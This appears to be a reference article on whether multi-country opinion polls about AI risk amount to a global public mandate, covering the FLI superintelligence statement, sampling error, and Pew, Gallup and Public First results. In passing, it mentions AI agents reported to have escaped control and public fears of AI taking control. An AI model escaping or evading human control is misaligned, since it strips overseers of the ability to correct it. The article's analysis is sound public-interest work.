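# Cross-national opinion polls on AI risk as evidence of a global public mandate

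## The claim that polls give a global mandate

Polling firms now interview people in dozens of countries about artificial intelligence (AI). They ask whether people expect AI to help or harm them, how much they worry about losing jobs to it or losing control of it, and, less often, what governments should do. Campaign groups, companies and politicians quote the answers in policy disputes. Some treat a percentage as an instruction that someone must carry out. When they attribute that instruction to the world's population, they are claiming a global mandate, meaning that people worldwide have authorized a particular actor to pursue a particular course on AI.

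### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* makes public support a condition for developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than every human at nearly every mental task. The institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 that works on the risks of powerful technologies, released the statement on 22 October 2025 (reported that day in Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*). The statement, which had 71,390 signatories by July 2026, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in".

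The second condition requires public buy-in, but the statement leaves open what would satisfy it. It does not specify whether buy-in in the United States would be enough or whether people in China, India and Nigeria must agree as well. Nor does it specify whether one favourable poll would be enough or whether support must last for years. Someone would also have to announce that the condition had been met, but the statement does not specify who.

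The closest measure of buy-in is *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults that the polling firm Bryson Gillette ran for FLI just before the launch. It counts people as "bought in" to superhuman AI if they would let companies develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Sixteen per cent were bought in, 64% were not, and 16% were ambiguous. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that the 64% combines two groups (FLI is a donor to Transformer's publisher). Thirty per cent of adults thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34% would allow it after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. If scientists reached the consensus that the statement requires, the 34% would presumably have few objections left. Together with the 16% already bought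 in, they make up half of US adults. It is unclear whether half would count as "strong" buy-in when 30% are opposed on any terms.

The vagueness drew criticism at once. The blogger thezvi, who signed the statement, described the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Dean Ball, a critic of the statement, objected that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", because enforcing it would take some form of global control. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, answered that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of starting a prohibition on a loose principle, but it works less well for the clause about ending one, because somebody has to decide when the ban stops.

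In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues draft a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training and inspect the chips used for it. Those two governments would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement, and other powerful states could join. Public support would matter to the extent that the governments on the council chose to heed it.

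### Who cites polls as public authority

FLI spoke for the public before the condition was defined. In the launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which FLI's website now dates to March 2026, the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that no developer had been "asking humanity if this is OK". He went on, "We did – and they think it’s unacceptable." FLI had asked 2,000 adults, all in the United States. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), FLI's summary of the results, refers only to Americans but assumes their views carry authority, saying that their preference for independent oversight "signals a clear mandate for policymakers and industry leaders".

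The argument predates the statement. In 2023, Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* asked whether AI companies had ever paused to find out if people wanted superintelligence, and cited a YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans in which 63% of voters wanted regulation to prevent it. Polling firms also use the word "mandate". In a memo on AI and the US economy, Blue Rose Research (2026) wrote, "The mandate from voters is clear." The firm interpreted this as a wish for government to protect voters without running the industry or handing out cheques.

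Those who want more AI built make similar appeals. The FII Institute, a Saudi foundation that hosts an annual gathering of investors and political leaders in Riyadh, commissions a yearly survey from the polling company Ipsos. In the foreword to the institute's *FII PRIORITY Compass 2025* (2025), its chairman, Richard Attias, reported that 77% of respondents in 32 countries wanted their country to build its own AI systems, "underscoring a global demand for technological sovereignty". A year later, according to The National's *Mena leads world in AI jobs optimism as calls for regulation grow* (2026), his successor at the head of the institute, Maha bint Mishari, took the 85% who favoured a worldwide regulatory framework as proof of "a global demand for human control". The 2025 survey had also found 87% support for such a framework. The two wishes are compatible, since a country can build its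 own systems under common rules. But a survey with dozens of questions produces many majorities, and its sponsor chooses which to present as a global demand.

In the United States, the campaign group Build American AI has claimed public support for an agenda that the technology industry favours. The group is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums), according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) describes the super PAC's backers as pushing for rapid AI development and lighter regulation. When Build American AI opened a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy that would override state laws, its director, Nathan Leamer, spoke of "broad public demand" for action by Congress but gave no figure, according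 to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). Even if the public does want Congress to act, that does not show whether people want looser or tighter rules.

Polls are used as evidence of a global mandate because nothing better is available. No election lets the world's population choose a policy on AI, and no parliament represents the whole world. The closest existing forum is probably the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, established by the United Nations General Assembly, which met in Geneva in July 2026. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Ambassadors represent governments, and each government has one vote in the General Assembly, whether it answers to ten thousand people or to more than a billion. The complaint that the public has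 little say is familiar even within democracies. US senator Bernie Sanders told a meeting that the public has had "virtually no input into the AI revolution", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. A poll is cheaper and quicker than an election, and its result looks like a vote count.

### Mandate, authorization and legitimacy

Polls resemble votes, which makes it easy to confuse several different ideas. A *mandate* is a claim to have received authority for a particular course of action. Suppose the owners in a block of flats elect a chairwoman who has promised to replace the roof. When she hires the roofers, she can claim a mandate because the owners voted her into office on that promise.

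A mandate rests on *authorization*, the act by which people give someone the right to decide for them. A man can authorize his sister to sell his house by signing a power of attorney. If he only tells friends that she is good with property, she still cannot sell it. Most of what pollsters collect on AI is likewise opinion rather than authorization.

*Normative legitimacy* means having the right to rule or decide. A referee properly appointed by the league has the right to award a penalty, even if the whole stadium believes he took a bribe. *Sociological legitimacy* means that the people affected believe someone has that right. A stranger in a yellow vest who collects parking fees in a field has sociological legitimacy as long as drivers believe he is the attendant, even though he has no right to charge them. A poll can record whether people believe an AI company or a UN body is entitled to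 decide, but however many do, the result doesn't show without further argument that the entitlement exists.

### What a sample can say about a population

Much of a poll's persuasive force comes from the mathematics of sampling, which is sound but shows only how far chance is likely to have moved the result. Suppose that a town has 200,000 adults, 60% of whom favour a new bridge, and someone puts every name into a drum and draws 2,000. The draw could by chance contain far too many opponents, but this is extremely rare. In about 95 of 100 such draws, the share in favour is within roughly two points of 60%. The size of the town hardly matters so long as it is much larger than the sample, so 2,000 names would serve almost as well for a whole country. Anyone can calculate this margin because the names are a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance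 of selection.

The *margin of error* reports that calculation. For a simple random draw of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a certain answer, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The margin of error is widest when opinion splits evenly. For 2,000 interviews, that maximum is 2.2 percentage points, the margin Bryson Gillette states for its survey. The survey's 64% therefore represents a range of roughly 62% to 66%, if random sampling error was the only source of error. Halving the margin would take four times as many interviews.

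The margin-of-error formula uses only the share and the number of people polled. It does not account for people the pollster could not reach, people who declined, or questions that steered people towards an answer. Bryson Gillette interviewed people partly by text message and partly through an online panel, then weighted the answers to match the national population. Such weighting usually widens the true margin somewhat, and 2.2 points is the margin for a simple random sample without weighting. Many online panels are opt-in, meaning that internet users sign up to take surveys. Even if a pollster selects randomly from such a panel, people outside it have no chance of being chosen.

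In the extreme case, a poll has no random sample. CGTN (2026), the international arm of China's state broadcaster, invited internet users to vote in five languages and collected 7,438 responses within 24 hours, of which 91.1% called for laws on the use of AI in the media. The margin-of-error formula would give about one point, but that figure would be meaningless because the respondents chose themselves. A larger sample would not correct for this, because it reduces only the error due to chance. For the 61,316 online interviews in the FII Institute's 2025 survey, the same formula gives a margin of 0.4 points, but the institute warns that in 13 of the 32 countries surveyed, respondents are more urban, educated or affluent than the population.

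### Five steps from interviews to a mandate

Inferring a global mandate from a set of interviews requires five separate claims. FLI's poll, the most explicit of the cases above, illustrates what each involves.

1. **The sample represents the world.** Aguirre's "humanity" lived in one country. Wider surveys come closer, but the wording still tends to outrun them. The FII Institute's 32 countries hold 66% of the world's population; on the web page for its report, FII Institute's *FII PRIORITY Compass 2025 Full Report* (2025), this becomes 60,000 respondents "representing two-thirds of humanity". Journalists do the same. GZERO Media (2026) answered the question of what worries "the world" from a survey of 15 countries, and Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, was reporting on 37.

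2. **The question measures the view claimed.** Tegmark said at the launch that 95% of Americans "don’t want a race to superintelligence". The figure is what remains after subtracting the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible. It therefore takes in people who were unsure, along with those content to leave superhuman AI to normal business processes, whom FLI's own pollster counted as bought in.

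3. **Respondents hold that view.** Bryson Gillette had to describe superhuman AI to people before asking about it, and only about half of the sample had thought with any frequency about the long-term effects of AI. Some answers will have reported a settled opinion. Others may have been non-attitudes, made up on the spot by people who had no opinion until the question arrived.

4. **The answers combine into one collective choice.** In the same survey 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and 64% supported an immediate pause until it is proven safe. At least 37% must have supported both. Yet a government cannot both halt development and let it go on slowly, and the two totals do not tell it which to do.

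5. **That choice authorizes someone.** A mandate needs a holder. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organizations came first and national regulators a close second, with the technology companies fourth. Later polling leaves the same gap. In an AP-NORC survey of October 2026, about eight in ten US adults called it extremely or very important that their government keep AI under human control; few, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), thought that either major party had an advantage in handling the matter.

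The claim to a mandate needs all five steps to hold, and strength in one cannot make up for failure in another. A flawless sample of the world's adults would not authorize anyone if the question had been about hopes and fears. If only Americans were asked who should decide, the poll would leave out most of the people whose mandate is being claimed, however well the question was worded.

A poll that fails as a mandate may still help politicians learn what their constituents want. Daniel Colson runs the AI Policy Institute, a US group that commissions many such polls. In January 2025, after the institute found that 73% of 1,228 Americans favoured mandatory safety measures and government approval before companies release advanced models, he said in Transformer's *Exclusive: Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* that politicians of both parties "can decide to do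 something different than what their constituents want", but ought to know what that is. Colson's claim depends on a sound sample of one country, a fair question and answers that people meant, but not on the poll giving anybody the right to decide.

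## What the multi-country polls have found

Six surveys supply most of the numbers that people quote about world opinion on AI. Pew Research Center, a non-partisan institute in Washington, asked about AI in its international survey in spring 2026. The polling company Gallup worked with Microsoft to ask people in 37 countries how they felt about AI. Diego-Rosell (2026) reported for Gallup in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* that optimism outweighed concern. Ipsos runs its own yearly AI Monitor as well as the FII Institute's surveys. Public First, a London research firm, polled 15 countries in June 2026. GZERO Media points out that the firm has no connection with Public First Action, an American political group backed by the AI company Anthropic. The other two surveys date from 2025. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) summarizes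 a study of trust in AI by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) ran the other survey for its *Human Development Report 2025*.

| Survey | Dates | Countries | Sample and mode | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February to June 2026 | 37 | 41,113 adults in 35 countries, plus US samples of 5,119 and 3,488; mode varies by country | Median of 37% more concerned than excited, 41% equally both; in 34 countries more people expect fewer jobs than more |
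| Gallup with Microsoft | April to July 2026 | 37 | At least 1,000 people per country | Positive feelings outweigh negative ones in 34 countries |
| Ipsos AI Monitor | June 2026 | 32 | Online | In earlier editions, majorities in most countries saw more benefits than drawbacks |
| Public First | June 2026 | 15 | More than 18,000 people | Just over a third rank AI among their top concerns for the next five years |
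| Gillespie and colleagues (Melbourne and KPMG) | November 2024 to January 2025 | 47 | More than 48,000 people, online | 66% use AI regularly; about half feel they do not understand it |
| UNDP | Published 2025 | 21 | Countries at different levels of human development | Six in ten expect AI to help their employment; 13% fear job losses |

Pew's 37 "countries" are 36 countries plus the West Bank and East Jerusalem. Pew has also changed how it interviews people in several of them over the years. It warns in the notes to its *Spring 2026 Global Attitudes Survey* (2026) that such a change makes a negligible difference to some questions and a large difference to others. Gallup's 37 countries are a first instalment. When the results came out in September 2026, Gallup still planned to ask its AI questions in 140 countries, according to Cave's *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*.

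### Mostly concerned or mostly positive

Pew Research Center asked people in 37 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Across countries, the median was 37% for "more concerned" and 41% for "equally both". Each median is the middle value when the countries are ranked by the share giving that answer. Every country has the same weight, so Singapore, with about six million people, counts as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The 37% is therefore not an estimate of the share of the world's adults who are mainly concerned. "Equally both" was the most common answer in about half of the countries. Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

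Opinion about jobs was more one-sided. In 34 of the 37 countries, more people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years than to increase it. In Australia, South Korea and the United States, around seven in ten or more expected a reduction. More people also expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it. No more than one in four people in any country expected a narrower gap, and in 29 countries the share was below 10%. But many people were unsure or expected little effect. Even in the most pessimistic countries, including South Korea, Greece and Canada, around four in ten or somewhat more expected a wider gap.

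On average across the countries Gallup polled, 72% of people felt curious, happy or excited about AI and 41% felt worried, sad or angry, Cave reports. More than 90% of people in China and Vietnam believed that AI would mostly make daily life better, as did more than two-thirds in Nigeria, Israel and Singapore. In the United States, only 36% thought AI was mostly helpful rather than harmful.

Gallup's national margins of error range from 2.2 to 4.9 points. Gallup conducted at least 1,000 interviews in every country, but a simple random sample of only 400 would give a margin of 4.9 points, so the sample design and weighting must have reduced the effective sample size by more than half in some countries. This hardly matters for the gap of more than 50 points between China and the United States, but it would matter for ranking countries with similar results.

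The headline results from Pew and Gallup conflict. Excitement led concern in one of the 37 countries Pew surveyed, while positive feelings led negative ones in 34 of Gallup's 37. Part of the reason is that Pew asked people to weigh excitement against concern, whereas Gallup let them report both, which is why its two averages can add up to 113%. The surveys also covered different countries. Pew did not include China or Vietnam, which have the highest figures in Cave's account of the Gallup results. A company or campaign group can therefore cite a reputable 37-country survey as evidence that the world is hopeful about AI or that it is worried.

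Public First's survey of 18,000 people in 15 countries found considerable worry about AI but no general rejection of it. According to GZERO Media, slightly more than one in three people counted the development of AI among their main worries for the coming five years, placing it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. Among the most common fears were lost jobs, loss of human control over advanced systems, and misuse by bad actors. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* emphasized other results from the same survey. In 11 of the 15 countries, a clear majority believed that China had overtaken the United States in AI capability, and more than three-quarters of all respondents thought it important to keep their data inside their own country. The finding about data has more to do with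 national control than with the safety of AI, and the two articles give rather different impressions of what respondents were worried about.

The older surveys add to the disagreement. In the UNDP's survey, six in ten expected AI to have a positive effect on their employment and only 13% feared job losses. That is hard to reconcile with Pew's result on jobs unless people expect to do better than their neighbours. The KPMG survey by Gillespie and colleagues found that 66% of people across 47 countries used AI regularly and on purpose, while Gallup found that 57% in the median country had never tried it. Gallup found far fewer users even though its survey was later and AI use has grown since early 2025. KPMG's respondents answered online, which probably explains much of the difference.

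Ipsos's monitor usually finds fairly hopeful views of AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that majorities in most countries see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, but that nervousness is growing. The yearly report draws on earlier editions of the monitor and several other surveys.

### The worried West and its exceptions

Pollsters agree more about which countries are most worried. The seven rich Western countries in Gallup's 37-country poll dominated its ranking of the most concerned. The United States came top, and the others were Britain, Ireland, Canada, New Zealand, Malta and the Netherlands. Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist who reported the results, calls this group the "worried West" and told Cave that its cluster of attitudes was "pretty unique". People there use AI a lot and worry about it a lot, and they tend to think it may help them personally but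 is less likely to help their country.

Public First found a similar pattern when it asked whether AI would make society better or worse. According to GZERO Media, the balance of opinion was most negative in the United States and Canada, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany, and most positive in Nigeria, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. Stanford HAI likewise finds the most optimism in Southeast Asia and lower expectations in North America and Europe.

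Data from Pew Research Center support a weaker version of this divide. Pew sorted 36 countries by World Bank income group and took the median in each half.

| Median share who say that | 18 high-income countries | 18 middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 55% | 36% |
| AI will widen the gap between rich and poor | 35% | 22% |
| They are more concerned than excited | 40% | 31% |
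| They are more excited than concerned | 14% | 13% |

People in middle-income countries were less worried about AI than people in rich ones but no more likely to be mainly excited, so the last row is evidence against describing the poorer world as enthusiastic. Many gave the mixed answer, and about a third were not sure on the jobs question. The table compares rich countries with middle-income ones such as Brazil, Kenya and Thailand, and includes no low-income countries.

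Beliefs about AI's effect on jobs and inequality follow national income fairly closely. In Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, which are among the poorest countries in Pew's survey, fewer people expect AI to eliminate jobs than in Australia or the United States. The general balance of concern and excitement follows income much less closely. Income also doesn't explain the results from Singapore, one of the richest countries in the world. Pew singles it out as an outlier on jobs, and in Gallup's survey more than two-thirds of its people thought that AI would mostly improve daily life.

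Most South Koreans expect AI to destroy jobs, but few are mainly concerned about it, a combination seldom found elsewhere. They are among the most likely anywhere to forecast job losses and greater inequality. In Australia, Canada, Greece, Italy, Poland and the United States, such forecasts go with high general concern, but South Koreans are among the least likely to be mainly concerned about AI. Pew Research Center found that 61% were equally concerned and excited and 21% mainly excited, which leaves at most 18% mainly concerned. South Koreans' expectations about jobs would therefore have been a poor guide to their general level of concern, and vice versa.

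Western countries also differ from one another. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* compares Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States with Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. All nine are rich, yet the English-speaking publics were consistently more negative. Majorities in most of the nine expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, but the same publics were comparatively positive about AI in healthcare and everyday tasks. A second nine-country survey, by the polling company Mandate, also found Americans and Britons more negative than continental Europeans. It sampled nearly 14,000 people, according to Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*. Part of what Gallup calls Western worry may therefore be specific to English-speaking countries, since five of its seven worried countries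 are mainly English-speaking and English is an official language in a sixth, Malta.

Familiarity with AI does not explain the differences between countries. China, Singapore and Israel have a larger proportion of daily users than the United States and are far more positive about AI, but so is Vietnam, which has a smaller proportion (12% against 23%). The relation is clearer within countries. Almost everywhere that Gallup asked, the heaviest users were the least anxious. Even so, 68% of Americans who used AI daily were worried about it, compared with 74% of those who had never used it and 80% of those who used it less often. The difference is modest and may arise because people who dislike AI avoid it.

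Husan Chahal, who studies AI risk for the National Bureau of Asian Research, offered Cave another explanation. Many governments, especially in Asia, present AI first as a tool of economic development, though she added that this "doesn't necessarily mean they’re unconcerned about catastrophic risks". Edward Lim, who runs a start-up programme in Vietnam for the National University of Singapore, saw mostly excitement there, which he attributed to wages still low enough for workers to compete with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). In Singapore, he thought concern was rising with news of agents that had escaped control. Both explanations are untested impressions, but in both, the national mood depends on conditions that could change.

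A national figure can hide divisions nearly as wide as those between countries. In the United States, 46% expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor, compared with 13% in Colombia, a difference of 33 points. Pew Research Center found a 31-point difference between liberals and conservatives within the United States on the same question. Views also differed by age, but not in the same direction everywhere. Americans under 35 were more likely than those over 50 to expect AI to increase inequality, while in Argentina, Chile, Hungary, Italy and Peru older people were more pessimistic.

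### Regulation

The attitudes described so far concern what AI will do. Questions about what governments should do come closer to measuring a mandate, and countries agree more on regulation than their hopes and fears about AI would suggest. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 70% of people across 47 countries thought that AI needed regulation. In the FII Institute's survey, 85% supported a worldwide framework, and the Middle East and North Africa was the most optimistic region about AI and jobs. Evidently, people can expect AI to benefit them and still want rules for it.

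The most specific result is on whether an independent authority should monitor and regulate generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports that majorities said yes in all 11 countries surveyed in spring 2024. Support ranged from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom.

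The survey also gave respondents different scenarios for AI in the workplace and asked how strictly governments should regulate it. Demand for strict rules was highest when the firm cut jobs without extra profit, and fell sharply when new jobs appeared alongside the lost ones. Left-leaning respondents wanted stricter rules than right-leaning ones, but the scenario shifted preferences across the whole political spectrum, and radical-right voters responded as much as anyone. Sacchi and Buzzelli conclude that there is an opening for regulation designed around labour, which they favour.

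The 11-country survey's result limits what a government can infer from a majority for "regulation". A person who wants a watchdog for AI may want it to be strict or lenient depending on what happens to jobs, and may not have had extinction or superintelligence in mind. The survey predates the public argument about both in September 2026. It supports creating some independent authority in those 11 countries, but not any conclusion about whether that authority should stop anyone from training a larger model. Respondents to Mandate's nine-country survey also leaned towards moderation, preferring rules to bans, but those nine countries are Western.

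### A pause and the risk to humanity

The clearest multi-country result on stopping AI development comes from a poll that POLITICO commissioned from Public First, conducted in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Spain from 13 to 15 September 2026. Public First interviewed more than 2,000 adults in each country and gives a margin of error of 2.2 points for each national sample. In the United States, 2,064 people answered online, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The poll followed an unusual week of news. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic on 8 September with a warning that AI could escape human control, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower AI development on 12 September.

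Respondents could say that AI is already advanced enough and further development should pause to reduce the risks, that development should continue because more powerful systems could bring significant benefits, or that they did not know. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom, and support for continuing ranged from 31% to 40% across the countries polled.

Respondents also rated how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Between 55% and 65% thought there was at least a "moderate" risk, with the highest figures in the United States, France, the United Kingdom and Canada. Between 22% and 33% thought the risk very small or non-existent.

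*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (The Blaze and Landymore, 2026) breaks down US results by vote in the 2024 presidential election.

| | All US adults | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause development | 48% | 44% | 58% |
| Continue development | 31% | 40% | 28% |
| Don't know | 22% | 16% | 13% |
| At least a moderate risk to humanity | 63% | 60% | 70% |

Some news outlets reported these results as majority support for a pause. Digi24, a Romanian news channel, reported that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe wanted to suspend AI development, but the same article gives figures of 45% for Germany and 51% for the United Kingdom. *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026), a nearly identical report on the Greek site topontiki.gr, uses the Greek term for a relative majority, or plurality, which can be less than half.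 The word probably changed in translation.

Support for a pause is at or below half in five of the six countries, which matters to anyone who claims a mandate. The unrounded British figure is 50.8% with a margin of error of 2.2 points, so the true share could be from 48.6% to 53%, and the poll doesn't show whether a majority of Britons want a pause. Leaving out people who said they didn't know would raise the American figure from 48% to about 61%. That calculation is legitimate if whoever makes it says so, but it excludes the more than a fifth of Americans who didn't pick a side.

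The lead of the pause over continuing is more secure. The margin of error for a lead is larger than for a single share, because a respondent who moves from one answer to the other changes the gap twice. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares giving the two answers and *n* is the number of interviews, the usual 95% margin for the gap between them is

1.96 × √((*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²) / *n*).

The published ranges allow a lead as small as 5.3 points, with 45.1% wanting a pause and 39.8% wanting to continue. With 2,000 interviews, the margin of error for that lead is 4.0 points. If the samples behave roughly like random ones, the lead in each of the six countries is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone. Trump voters make up only part of the American sample, so their split of 44% to 40% is too close to call.

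The share of people worried about extinction also depends on which answers are counted. Among Americans, 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. A large majority of 63% therefore saw at least a moderate risk, but only 37% saw at least a significant one. Across the six countries an average of 12% thought destruction almost certain, so Americans were more likely than average to hold that view. People who see a moderate risk don't necessarily want development to stop. The share of Americans who saw at least a moderate risk was 15 points higher than the share who chose a pause, so at least 15% saw the danger but did not choose a pause.

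Some support for caution remained when the poll raised the possibility of falling behind other countries in AI. Digi24 reports that 53% in both Canada and the United Kingdom would accept that their country might fall behind if that meant putting safety first. Nearly half of Trump voters took the opposite view, that the United States should not fall behind even if staying ahead involved risks. The main question on a pause did not mention the possibility of falling behind. According to news accounts, the answer options also did not specify who would impose the pause, how long it would last or whether China would have to observe it.

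Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a US think tank, dismissed the poll as an ordinary technology panic, with few bad effects today and much fear of the future. He noted that in every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents had rarely or never used AI, and he expected fear to fade as people gained experience with it. Gallup's American figures only partly support this. Daily users are the least worried group, but two-thirds of them are still worried. Most people in the six countries also did not suspect that the warnings were a sales technique. Only 26% of Americans thought so, according to Landymore, and in all six countries people leaned towards believing that the AI companies' staff meant what they said.

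Other polls of Americans help show how much can be concluded from the 48% result. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five other national polls. In one by CBS News and YouGov, from 16 to 18 September, 12% of US adults wanted companies to stop AI development and 43% wanted them to slow it down. In a Quinnipiac University poll a week later, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down until then. The questions and the number of options differed. All three polls found that many Americans want AI development to slow down or stop, but the share who wanted a halt was 12%, 30% or 48% depending on the poll, and an honest account of American opinion would have to give all three figures.

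### Where pollsters have asked about a pause

The POLITICO poll covered six rich countries with about 8% of the world's population. Five of them, the United States, Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Germany, had the most negative views of AI's effect on society in Public First's own survey of June 2026. The sixth was Spain. About half of adults in that survey's most pessimistic countries support a pause, but this is not grounds for assuming the same level of support in Nigeria, Vietnam or India.

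We can't assume that people in countries such as Nigeria would reject a pause. In South Korea, people's general mood about AI is a poor guide to a particular belief about it, and support for regulation is strong even in regions that expect AI to bring jobs. Only a poll that asks Nigerians directly, and presents the drawbacks and alternatives, can show whether they want developers to stop. Public First's June survey included Nigeria, India, Indonesia, Brazil, Mexico, South Africa and Vietnam, and loss of human control was among the common fears across its 15 countries. But the survey measured worry, and people who worry about losing control of AI may still want their own country to build more of it.

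Pollsters have asked about extinction from AI in few countries. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of 1,785 survey questions from 50 countries, sorts similar questions into groups. Two of the groups deal with extinction. One covers a single country, the other covers two, and together they contain eight questions. The database does not include every poll, but eight is a very small share of its questions. *What does the public think about AI*, a review by the AI governance research centre GovAI, is also geographically limited. It draws mainly on evidence from North America and Europe, especially the United States and the United Kingdom, and cautions against generalizing to other regions.

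Pollsters have asked mainly people in rich Western countries about a pause. In the surveys with the widest coverage of Asia, Africa and Latin America, they have mostly asked about people's feelings, expectations, use and trust, and whether they want rules in general. A campaigner who uses the six-country poll to show support for a policy, and the 37-country polls to call that support global, is claiming the agreement of people whom neither group of pollsters asked about the policy.

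## Who the polls leave out

Polls can leave people out in several ways. Pollsters may never work in their country, or may poll there only online, which excludes anyone without an internet connection. Some people may take part but hide their real opinions. In online polls, computer programs may also fill in questionnaires in place of people the poll never reached.

### Countries that pollsters seldom reach

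The 2026 Pew Research Center survey did not cover China or any low-income countries. The low-income countries it left out include Afghanistan, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has more than 100 million people. Chinese regulations require surveys commissioned from abroad to use a licensed firm and get official approval.

Gallup's poll of 37 countries fills part of both gaps, and it suggests that worry about AI is not confined to the West. ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026), an article in a Paraguayan newspaper, places Afghanistan, Malawi, Bangladesh, Egypt and the Palestinian territories at the pessimistic end of the ranking. Negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones only in Egypt, the Palestinian territories and the United States. The countries that pollsters usually skip may therefore not share the optimism of Vietnam or Nigeria.

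The Malawian result is weak evidence on its own, though. Only 12% of adults there had heard of AI, and 3% had used it. Gallup asked about AI's expected effects only among people who had heard of it, who would number about 120 in a sample of 1,000. The margin of error for 120 interviews is about nine percentage points, even before accounting for the sample design.

The widest probability sample to have covered AI dates from 2021. It comes from the World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts every two years for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. Interviewers asked 125,911 people whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. They introduced AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own", according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025). Worldwide, 39% said AI would mostly help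 and 28% said it would mostly harm, according to Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2023.

Those figures predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and people no longer picture the same thing when they hear the term "AI". In late 2025 Gallup tested draft questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, who mostly took AI to mean chatbots. The World Risk Poll dropped AI entirely from its 2023 and 2025 questionnaires, although the 2025 edition reached 143,459 people in 140 countries and territories, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026).

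Gallup asked about AI again in its 2026 World Poll, which carries the foundation's questions, and ABC Color expects results from countries beyond the first 37 in January 2027. Lau and Nugroho wrote in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that "no standardized global data exist yet" on how people think about AI.

Several organizations write as if such data existed. UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) describes the agency's poll as "representing 63% of the world's population". That figure, like the FII Institute's "two-thirds of humanity", counts everyone living in the countries surveyed. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that runs online discussions about AI called Global Dialogues, claims to ask "a representative sample of the globe". CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* reports more than 6,000 participants in 70 countries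 over seven rounds, an average of about 86 per country. That is enough to collect a range of views, but a random sample of 86 would have a margin of error of more than ten percentage points.

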